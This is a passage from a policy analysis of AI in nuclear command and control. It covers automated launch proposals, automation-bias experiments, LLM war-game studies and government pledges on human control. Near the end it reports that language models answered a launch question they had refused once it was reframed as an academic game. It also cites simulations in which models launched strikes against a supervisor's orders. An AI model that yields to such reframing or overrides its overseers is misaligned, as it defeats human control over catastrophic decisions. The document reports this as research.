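Lowther also wants adversaries never to doubt, "even for a moment", that the United States can command its forces. Deterrence can work with much less certainty than that, because an attacker needs to be confident of escaping retaliation. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that a valid order would reach a single submarine, the attacker would still be accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing its largest cities, and it is hard to think of a gain worth that risk. Leaders who believed that war was coming anyway might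 accept it. But Lowther and McGiffin concede that a force built to ride out an attack could deter one.

### Remedies that leave the decision to people

Lowther and McGiffin say that each of their first three options has drawbacks. Riding out an attack would require radically changing a modernization plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years, and accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. The cost is a real objection, but the deaths do not count against this option in particular, because firing back does not stop warheads already on their way. An automated launch could at most destroy weapons that the enemy had held back.

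Lowther and McGiffin's article passes over several less drastic measures. One is a return to pre-delegation, under which a general in a command aircraft could order retaliation after the warheads exploded, so no one would have to decide before they arrived. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the standard worry that a rogue officer might misuse this authority. But Lowther and McGiffin cannot object that pre-delegation takes the decision away from the president, because a launch computer would do the same.

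O'Brien suggests giving American submarines a "letter of last resort", as Britain already does. The British prime minister writes instructions by hand, and the captain opens them only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter works even if no part of the command system survives. O'Brien also lists mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure, and mid-air refuelling for the next Air Force One, so that a president could stay aloft longer. The National Interest reports that Representatives Don Bacon, a Republican, and Seth Moulton, a Democrat, think it is time to consider restarting an airborne alert, a ground-mobile one, or both.

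Some of the remedies are automated. Horowitz and colleagues propose uncrewed aircraft that would relay messages if satellites failed, and networks that would repair themselves after jamming or physical damage. These would strengthen the thin line without giving machines any part in the launch decision.

Lowther answers that modern versions of the existing equipment may still be too slow. That may be true, but neither a letter in a safe nor an officer with authority to act after an attack depends on speed. The third premise looks like the weakest of the four, because Lowther and McGiffin would have to show that all these measures fail, even in combination, and they discuss hardly any of them.

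### Whether a machine can decide reliably enough

Lowther and McGiffin concede several points against the fourth premise. They compare their system with AlphaGo Zero, the program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, but acknowledge that nuclear war offers no such chance to learn by repetition. They also write that AI is "no panacea" and that its failures are numerous.

O'Brien adds that Go is also a poor comparison because both players can see every stone on the board. In a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to flood the sensors with false data, and early fighting may destroy sensors and communications links. The designers would have to decide in advance how the computer should interpret missing data. If it treated the loss of a satellite as a sign of attack, a malfunction could start a war, but if it ignored the loss, an attacker could disable the satellites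 first and the computer would fail to respond.

Petrov's reasoning about the small number of missiles is the usual example of what a machine would miss, but this objection to automation has weakened since 2019. A current AI system could easily consider the number of missiles, the political news and a new satellite's record of faults. Lowther predicted that the limits of the technology would not last "one, five, or ten years", and he was largely right.

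The lack of real attacks to test against is a harder problem, because improving the software does not provide real test cases. Sometimes the evidence is also ambiguous. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing to strike first may look just like one that fears a strike and is getting ready to launch under attack. If both produce the same signals, better analysis of those signals cannot tell them apart.

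Lowther's main reply is that people make mistakes too. They suffer from stress, bias and groupthink, and nobody expects them to be right every time. He argues that the safety record comes from layers of protection rather than perfect individuals, and that an automated system would also have such layers.

This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection of a machine, but it leaves open how reliable the machine would have to be. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 work out at about 143 possible threats a year. If a launch computer judged events at that rate for fifty years, it could make no more than about one error in 700,000 judgments to keep the chance of a single mistaken launch to 1 percent. To show that it was that reliable, at 95 percent confidence, engineers would need more than two million realistic tests without a failure, and these would have to be simulations. Most possible threats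 are easy to dismiss, so perhaps only the serious alarms should count. At the rate of six in seven years, the limit would be one error in about 4,300 judgments, and engineers would need nearly 13,000 such tests.

The human record does not meet this standard either. Officers judged 999 possible threats in those seven years without a mistaken launch, but that rules out only error rates above about 0.3 percent. So Lowther is right that nobody has proved that people are reliable enough.

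In 1979 and 1980, the layers of checking consisted of people at different command posts with separate data, whereas several programs trained on the same simulations could all make the same mistake. Confusion and doubt also tend to prevent a launch in a human system, because nothing happens unless somebody acts, while an automated system with authority to launch goes ahead unless something stops it.

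An enemy might also find a flaw in the software. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with secret access to the other side's command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. A launch computer with a hidden weakness could therefore encourage the attack it was meant to deter.

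Even people who expect AI to make nuclear forces safer tend not to support automated launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite for the benefits of AI in early warning, insist on a "human in the loop" for choosing targets and using nuclear weapons.

### Launch and recommendation need different premises

An automated recommendation would leave the decision with a person. It is much easier to argue for than an automated launch decision, because the argument needs only weak versions of two of the premises.

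| Premise | Needed for automated launch | Needed for automated recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | People cannot finish before impact | A machine can save some of the minutes that people now spend |
| 2. Prompt retaliation | The order must go out before impact | Not needed; advice also helps a leader who waits |
| 3. No other remedy | Everything else is inadequate | Not needed; the country can adopt other remedies too |
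| 4. Reliability | The machine is almost never wrong, with nobody to correct it | A person with the machine does better than a person without it |

Lowther and McGiffin's own text supports the right-hand column better than the left. They write that AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and choosing among planned options. They add that this would ease the shortage of time only slightly, so they go on to consider automated launch. But a shortage of time is a reason for automated launch only if the second and third premises hold.

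O'Brien, who opposes automated launch completely, is enthusiastic about machines that help analysts. His example is the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 the United States photographed it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Nobody at the CIA connected the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that matched the two sets of pictures could have warned them that nuclear warheads might already be there.

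*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists features that make using AI in nuclear forces less risky: low stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for judging the result, and a way to isolate the system if it fails. Matching photographs of ships meets most of these conditions, since there are days to spare and people can check the answer. Using AI to make recommendations to the president during an attack meets few of them, and automated launch meets none.

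Even the weak version of the fourth premise is demanding. A person who simply accepts what a machine reports may do worse than a person without one. Shanahan warns that AI spread throughout the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they see, even if they keep the final decision. The table cannot show whether officers would check such advice under a deadline, because that depends on how people behave.

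### Whether better warning buys time

Contrary to the usual argument, Horowitz and colleagues say that automating the steps before and after the launch decision gives the person making it more time to think.

By the earlier estimates, a president who waits for radar to confirm an ICBM attack has about six minutes to decide. Assessment takes about two minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes another three or four. If machines did both instantly, the president would have nearly twelve minutes, about twice as long.

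However, most of that gain would come from automating the launch steps, and the slow ones, such as comparing codes, are also safeguards. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer steps mean fewer chances to stop an accident or misuse. Automating only the assessment would give the president about eight minutes instead of six, if officers did not spend the extra two checking the machine's assessment.

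Better software could help more by making warnings more accurate or by providing them earlier. A leader who trusts the sensors wastes less time on doubtful alarms. Software that scans intelligence for unusual military activity might give hours or days of strategic warning. It might also reassure a government that nobody is preparing an attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, similarly credits AI with faster decisions and better strategic warning, but also warns of new vulnerabilities that could lead to inadvertent escalation.

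But machine warning gives governments more time to deliberate only if they don't change their war plans to use up the extra minutes. American planners added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan in the 1970s, when warning satellites gave them more time. Machine warning could similarly lead a country to plan for launch on warning if it has so far had too little time to do so.

### One side's machine and the other side's clock

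A launch computer in Russia would shorten the time available to correct a mistake, though not America's warning time, because Russian missiles would fly no faster. If Russian sensors reported an American attack that did not exist, officials in Washington might now have some minutes to notice the alert and telephone Moscow. If a computer could launch within seconds, the call would come too late. American commanders would know this and would have a reason to prepare an equally fast response, perhaps with a computer of their own. Russian leaders would then lose the minutes they might have had to correct a false alarm in the United States.

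Automated trading has shown how fast such reactions can happen. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction from a nuclear exchange could not be reversed.

The spiral could also begin long before any launch, with software that assesses strategic warning. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB program built to compare Soviet and American strength and indicate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what the leaders already feared, so its results confirmed those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers and may have found numbers especially convincing. During the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some of its forces. VRYAN controlled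 no weapons, but it made the United States look more dangerous than it was. If both sides used such programs to assess each other, they could come to overestimate the threat faster.

In his reply to his critics, Lowther expects that Russia and China, "unencumbered by Western values", may force the United States to adopt systems its leaders now rule out. A Russian or Chinese planner could reason the same way about Washington. This reasoning would drive such a race, and both sides could end up with launch computers that neither wanted.

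Lowther and McGiffin's third option would deliberately shorten the time the other side has to respond. They credit this kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, which did follow American missile deployments in Europe. But they concede that if a power such as China refused to negotiate, the result would be a race for the ability to strike first.

Horowitz and colleagues expect the pressure to be greatest on states that doubt their own ability to retaliate. A government confident that its submarines would survive a first strike gains little from automation, because it could still retaliate if it missed an alarm. Chinese officials have worried that they would fail to detect a sudden disarming strike, so they have been more concerned about missing a real attack than about believing a false one, the reverse of the American priority. They have invested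 in AI partly for that reason. By this logic, anything that makes an adversary less confident that its forces would survive makes automation more attractive to it.

So far there is little sign of a race to automate launch. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers fully autonomous nuclear systems "not terribly likely", because control of nuclear weapons is the last power a leader would hand to a computer, though it names Perimetr as a partial exception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to delegate such decisions.

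That last claim is doubtful, because an autocrat who fears a coup could see automation as a way to keep power. Even an autocrat who makes the launch decision personally has to trust generals to carry it out. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

### Automation as a means of coercion

A state might also automate launch to deter others, even with plenty of time to decide. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of the theory of nuclear bargaining. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state would be close to suicide, so the target may not believe it. An automatic response avoids this problem because no one has to choose to carry it out. Similarly, in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other, a driver who throws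 the steering wheel out of the window can no longer choose to swerve. In a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, Schelling reasoned that the more automatic the response, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin only warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the other two, he also threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. He kept control of that decision in one of them, while in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. People estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should ignore it.

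The researchers ran the experiment three times: with 800 members of the public in September 2023, with about 1,060 more in February 2024, and with 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. In the first survey, the automated version stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later two surveys, which weakened the contrast between the versions and made the test harder.

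| | Public | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would launch | 12 to 13 points higher if automated | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 percent) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower in the first survey; no significant difference in the second | About 9 points lower if automated |
| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | About 13 points higher in the first survey | No significant difference |

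In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later summary for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the effect on the public's belief at over 13 points and call the results sobering. They also call the effects modest and the results somewhat inconsistent, which is the better description. MPs became more willing to back down but did not find the automated threat more believable. In a sample of 117, nine points is ten or eleven people.

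Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. Because nobody can bargain with a computer, MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when one was involved, and so preferred the safer course. Or they may have thought they could justify retreat to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. Its results suggest that an automated threat could work by making people uncertain, even if it does not convince them.

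In the scenario, everyone also knew that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed the hardest part of making such a threat. A real government would have to prove this without revealing software in which an enemy might find a flaw. It would also have a strong reason to bluff, since pretending to have a system would bring the same advantage with none of the risk. Horowitz and colleagues compare a government that can't prove its system is on to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know the car is out of control.

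The Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret from the United States, which fits the aim of reassuring Soviet leaders but would have made no sense if the aim had been to frighten the United States. A state that wanted a launch computer for coercion would have to make it public, but would not need it to be very reliable, because fear of an accident might persuade the other side to give way.

The stronger second-strike forces that Schwartz and Horowitz recommend would reduce the defensive motive for automating launch decisions, as would longer decision times. Neither would have much effect on a leader who was losing a conventional war and wanted a threat too dangerous for others to test.

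## Human judgement with machine advice and a deadline

A government can rule out automated launch and still leave the decision to software in practice, if the president simply approves what the software recommends. How well that approval protects against error depends on whether the president, or an officer on the call, could notice a mistake in time.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

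Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. In missile warning, an officer who distrusts a true alarm may cause the country to lose its silo missiles, but trusting a false alarm is much worse because it may help to start a nuclear war.

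Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow such advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to say whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

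People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about the technology switched about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident about it. People also preferred an AI program that was "still undergoing testing" to a human analyst described in the same words.

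Much of the advice was right, so switching was not always an error. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that the public followed wrong AI advice 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas testing made little difference to how often the public switched.

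This is encouraging evidence that trained officers can resist automation bias, though the cadets volunteered for the study and took part after three more years of public experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. It is based on about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right.

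### Less time to check

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a deadline, because the time limits applied to the first answer, before any advice arrived, and the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a medical experiment on machine advice and time pressure, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

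| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| How far experts moved towards the AI's estimate | 48% of the way | 54% of the way |
| Right answers that wrong AI advice overturned | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The countdown made the experts rely on the AI somewhat more, but did not make them abandon right answers more often. When they did abandon one, their new estimate was further off under the countdown, though with 19 cases in each condition the difference could easily be due to chance. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On average the AI helped, and more so when time was short. This is the best argument for giving machine advice to people in a hurry.

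Other research on time pressure has mixed results. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at a case before the advice arrived, and were less likely to follow the advice blindly if they had enough time afterwards. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their own first answer and accept the machine's. These results don't necessarily conflict. Someone with time to think may accept more good advice and reject more bad advice, so a change in the overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether the deadline did harm.

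In missile warning, it is hard to give officers time to form their own judgement before they see a machine's advice. A pathologist can look at the tissue first, but a warning officer can see a missile only through sensors and software. If software also writes the first draft of the threat assessment, as the Pentagon now plans, officers may never form a view of their own before reading that draft.

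### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

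Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. Errors in the automated tracking and identification equipment set off the accidents, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them more likely. That practice matters as much as the operators' psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organization instructs its staff to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures. Training the operators to be more sceptical would not correct that fault.

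The crew also treated silence as evidence of hostility, although a broken transponder is as silent as an enemy missile. NORAD's reported crisis rule about unexplained sensor failures had the same weakness. Coalition aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles in the sky over Iraq, so an alarm needed strong supporting evidence to be credible. The computer's classification did not supply that context, and the crew had little time to add it.

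Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be just as deadly. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own wrong judgement. A rule to distrust the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner. More time might have helped in both cases, because both crews thought they were about to be attacked and could not safely wait.

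### How far this applies to a president

The findings apply best to the officers who assess a warning. Like the cadets, they train for the task and can look at more than one source of data. But the cadets did well partly because they paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, and realistic tests of that kind are not possible for nuclear warning software.

A president is in a weaker position, because a president on a telephone line can't inspect the satellite data and has to judge the people who report on it. The harder rounds of the aircraft experiment most resemble this situation. In those rounds, the picture hid one of the three features that people needed to identify the plane, so nobody could check the advice. But Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out when they measured automation bias.

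Those people may not mention the machine. An officer who says "high confidence" may be passing on a program's estimate, an independent judgement or a mixture of the two. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events and may have no time to ask in a crisis. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in assessments that support nuclear options.

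The stakes might make a president more careful than someone taking an online survey. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who believed the stakes were higher took longer to make AI-assisted diagnoses. A president deciding whether to launch on warning has a deadline and cannot take longer. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. This would help protect against a false alarm, but it would also make a president more likely to doubt a real one.

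Experience with a machine can make people trust it more or less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a warning system could therefore make its rare mistakes harder to catch. Frequent false alarms lead people to discount the system, as Petrov's distrust of the new Soviet satellites illustrates.

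The experiments show that people with full authority to reject wrong advice sometimes follow it, even when they could have seen the mistake themselves. They don't provide an error rate for presidents. The cadets' 8.3 percent came from an easy task with no consequences, and there is no good way to adjust it for fear, fatigue, the influence of advisers and the knowledge that a country's survival is at stake.

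### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several recent studies have tested a different sort of machine adviser, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen nuclear move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

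The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for use against military forces, in 95 percent of the 21 games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened an all-out strike. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a known final turn. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 without a deadline, around the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, beyond an explicit threat of a strategic strike. In two of the deadline games it ended in all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident escalated its move beyond what it had chosen. Claude's median peak was about 850 with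 or without a deadline. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

The deadline made defeat final at a known moment, which gave a losing side a reason to gamble. It did not reduce the models' time to think, because each turn allowed the same steps of reasoning. Launch on warning puts similar pressure on leaders, but it also leaves them little time to check the evidence, which the games did not test. Payne also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, such as fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime, so the story may have caused some of the change.

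In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with different countries as the decision-maker, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers choosing nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers.

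The two studies' results probably differ more because of their designs than because of the models. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could win or lose. Neither design reproduces a real crisis, and Payne's games had no human players to compare the models with. In an earlier war game without nuclear options, which Jensen and colleagues cite, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

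The models' answers were also unstable, a more useful finding for anyone thinking of asking a model for advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, shuffling only the order of the options, all five answers agreed just 43 percent of the time. Three models became more likely to choose a nuclear option after the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. A staff officer under pressure might easily include such sentences in a question.

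*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested how language affects models' decisions in an escalating conflict. Nine models received the same record of nine rounds and had to choose the final move, which could be a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine answered once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal is weak protection if rewording the question gets round it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

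These studies illustrate a risk that arises before a launch decision. An analyst may use a language model to summarize intelligence or sketch an adversary's options, and the result may reach a nuclear planner without any sign that a model produced it. No government is known to use a language model to order a launch. The studies provide almost no evidence about the reliability of missile-warning software, which classifies heat and radar signals and does not choose strategies.

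### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The wording of each promise determines whether it limits machine advice or only requires a human to give the final order.

| Commitment | Operative words | Does it cover automated recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, through the word "informing", but without saying how much involvement is enough |
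| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | No; it concerns what happens after the decision |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, where the advice comes from those systems |

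The three Western governments made their commitment in a joint paper to the United Nations. The commitment does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes, but it is the broadest promise that any nuclear-armed state has made, because it covers actions critical to informing the decision, which plainly include assessing a warning. The promise is still easy to satisfy, because an officer who approved every machine assessment without reading it would be "involved".

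Shanahan also notes that an early American draft of an international declaration on military AI contained nearly the same commitment, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for states to train people to reduce the risk of automation bias. The commitments in the table are to human control of nuclear weapons, but they do not mention automation bias.

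President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, reached their understanding at a meeting in Peru. It was China's first such statement with the United States, but it is not binding and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response without breaking the understanding. Even Perimetr might meet its terms, because the system's duty crew makes the final decision.

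In the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine. This protects against AI forging or executing an order, but AI advice could still persuade a president to give one.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), Resolution 80/23, has the strongest wording on human control. Its first operative paragraph, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" human control and oversight of the whole command system, including any parts that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Mexico proposed the resolution. An Assembly committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.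 The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Opposing it does not imply support for automated launch, since three of the opponents had made a promise almost as broad three years earlier. But their votes show that they would not accept the demand in this form from states without nuclear weapons. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

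Russia has the least clear position of the major powers. Jensen and colleagues count it among the seven nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, that have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They do not quote the Russian statement. Russia voted against the resolution, has no agreement with the United States like China's, and keeps Perimetr in service. It may still firmly intend to leave the launch decision to people, but other governments have little to rely on.

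### Making the promise testable

Violations of a promise of human control are hard to detect, because almost any system has a person somewhere in it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn this broad principle into operational safeguards.

One possible safeguard is to have a second group of officers assess the raw sensor data without seeing the machine's conclusion. Separate feeds to different command posts allowed people to make a similar check in 1979 and 1980. The benefit depends on the officers judging independently. If three officers each had the cadets' 8.3 percent chance of following wrong advice and judged separately, all three would be wrong about once in 1,750 cases. That rate could be close to one in twelve if they all looked at the same screen and heard each other's opinions.

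A government could measure this by feeding wrong machine assessments into exercises without telling the officers. If the officers caught the mistake in all of 59 such exercises, the government could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than one in twenty under similar conditions. That is a modest standard for nuclear weapons, but it is far more informative than a statement that a human is in the loop. Any language model used in planning could be tested in a comparable way with the methods of Jensen and colleagues, by asking the same question repeatedly, changing the order of the options and the country involved, and checking whether the recommendation stays the same.

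Another possible safeguard is a minimum time for deliberation. By the earlier estimates, a president facing an ICBM attack has 16½ to 19 minutes if the decision period starts with the satellite warning, and 5½ to 7 if it starts with radar confirmation. A ten-minute minimum would fit only into the longer period, and the first radar reports would arrive towards the end of it. In an attack by a submarine close to shore, the minimum would rule out launching before impact. Other governments could not easily verify such a rule, and a president with sole authority could ignore it unless the equipment enforced the delay. Any minimum longer than about 19 minutes would rule out launch on warning altogether.

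## Ways to remove the deadline

A president can deliberate for more than about nineteen minutes only if the country can accept the warheads landing before it launches its silo missiles. Several proposals would therefore change the forces and the war plans instead of the person who decides. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 officials and experts, then tested their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They sorted the options by whether they give the president more time, help the president use the time better, make a quick decision less necessary, or give up the ability to launch quickly. They support measures of every kind except the last.

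The table compares how the main proposals affect the time left to decide, which is flight time minus the time needed for detection, assessment, the conference, sending the order, and launch and escape.

| Measure | How it relieves the pressure | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence on preparations for an attack | More time | Starts the discussion before the missiles fly |
| Launch notices and shared warning data | More time | Shortens assessment |
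| Exercises and a crisis handbook | Better use of time | Shortens the conference |
| Submarines, mobile missiles and communications that survive | Less need to hurry | Changes no term, but makes missing the deadline less costly |
| A delayed order that the president can cancel | Less need to hurry | Removes the deadline set by the president's own death |
| De-alerting | Gives up the option | Makes launch take longer than the enemy missile's flight |
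| Retiring the silo missiles | Gives up the option | Removes the deadline set by the silos |

### Earlier warning and better preparation

Chambers and colleagues see more benefit in detecting preparations for an attack than in improving missile sensors. During the Cold War, American analysts knew what Soviet nuclear forces did on a normal day and could spot departures from it, but that skill has since faded. They argue that a mistaken report of preparations would do limited harm because officials would respond by planning, not launching. This is true only if officers don't accept such a report as a substitute for a second sensor. Blair says NORAD made that substitution during a crisis.

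The cheapest improvement is for the president and advisers to practice. The study proposes a handbook for each nuclear-armed adversary and yearly exercises for the president's main advisers, with a former politician playing the president if the president is too busy. Officials are hard to schedule, and some may fear that news of a poor performance will leak. Exercises could save minutes that a president would otherwise spend learning what the options mean, though they can't lengthen the half hour.

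### Launch notices and shared warning data

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other at least 24 hours in advance when and where they will launch a long-range ballistic missile and where it should land. When Russia suspended its part in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. Radar operators who have received a notice can recognize the launch within seconds. In 1995, Norway gave notice of a rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators.

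In 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warning data, but it never opened. A bipartisan commission on US nuclear strategy wanted to revive the idea in 2009, according to *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012). The commission worried more about a hasty Russian launch than about an American one, and also recommended better Russian warning systems. Chambers and colleagues suggest that the United States could help Russia reduce its false alarms.

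Shared data would be most useful for explaining a test or a rocket launched by a third country. They would help less with the most dangerous kind of false alarm, because a Russian officer who suspects an American attack has good reason to distrust American data that show no attack. A continuous feed would be harder to fake than a denial by telephone, but losing it in a crisis would be alarming.

### Forces and orders that survive

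A president has less reason to hurry if enough weapons to retaliate will survive the attack. Submarines at sea already provide most of this reassurance, and in a crisis the United States could send more of them to sea and put bombers back on alert. Chambers and colleagues want the forces to plan and rehearse these steps.

The study describes a mobile land-based missile as the most straightforward way to make the force much harder to destroy. The Obama administration considered one to increase decision time, but chose to replace the Minuteman with another silo missile. A mobile version would be expensive, disrupt the replacement programme and meet political resistance, so the study recommends only that engineers keep one possible.

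Nuclear command communications need more work. Planners designed the command system for a sudden, massive attack and a quick reply, but a nuclear war is more likely to follow a long conventional one. A network that could survive both and still carry an order would ease the pressure on a president to launch early for fear of losing contact with the forces. It would not protect missiles in silos, so the pressure to launch them before they are destroyed would remain.

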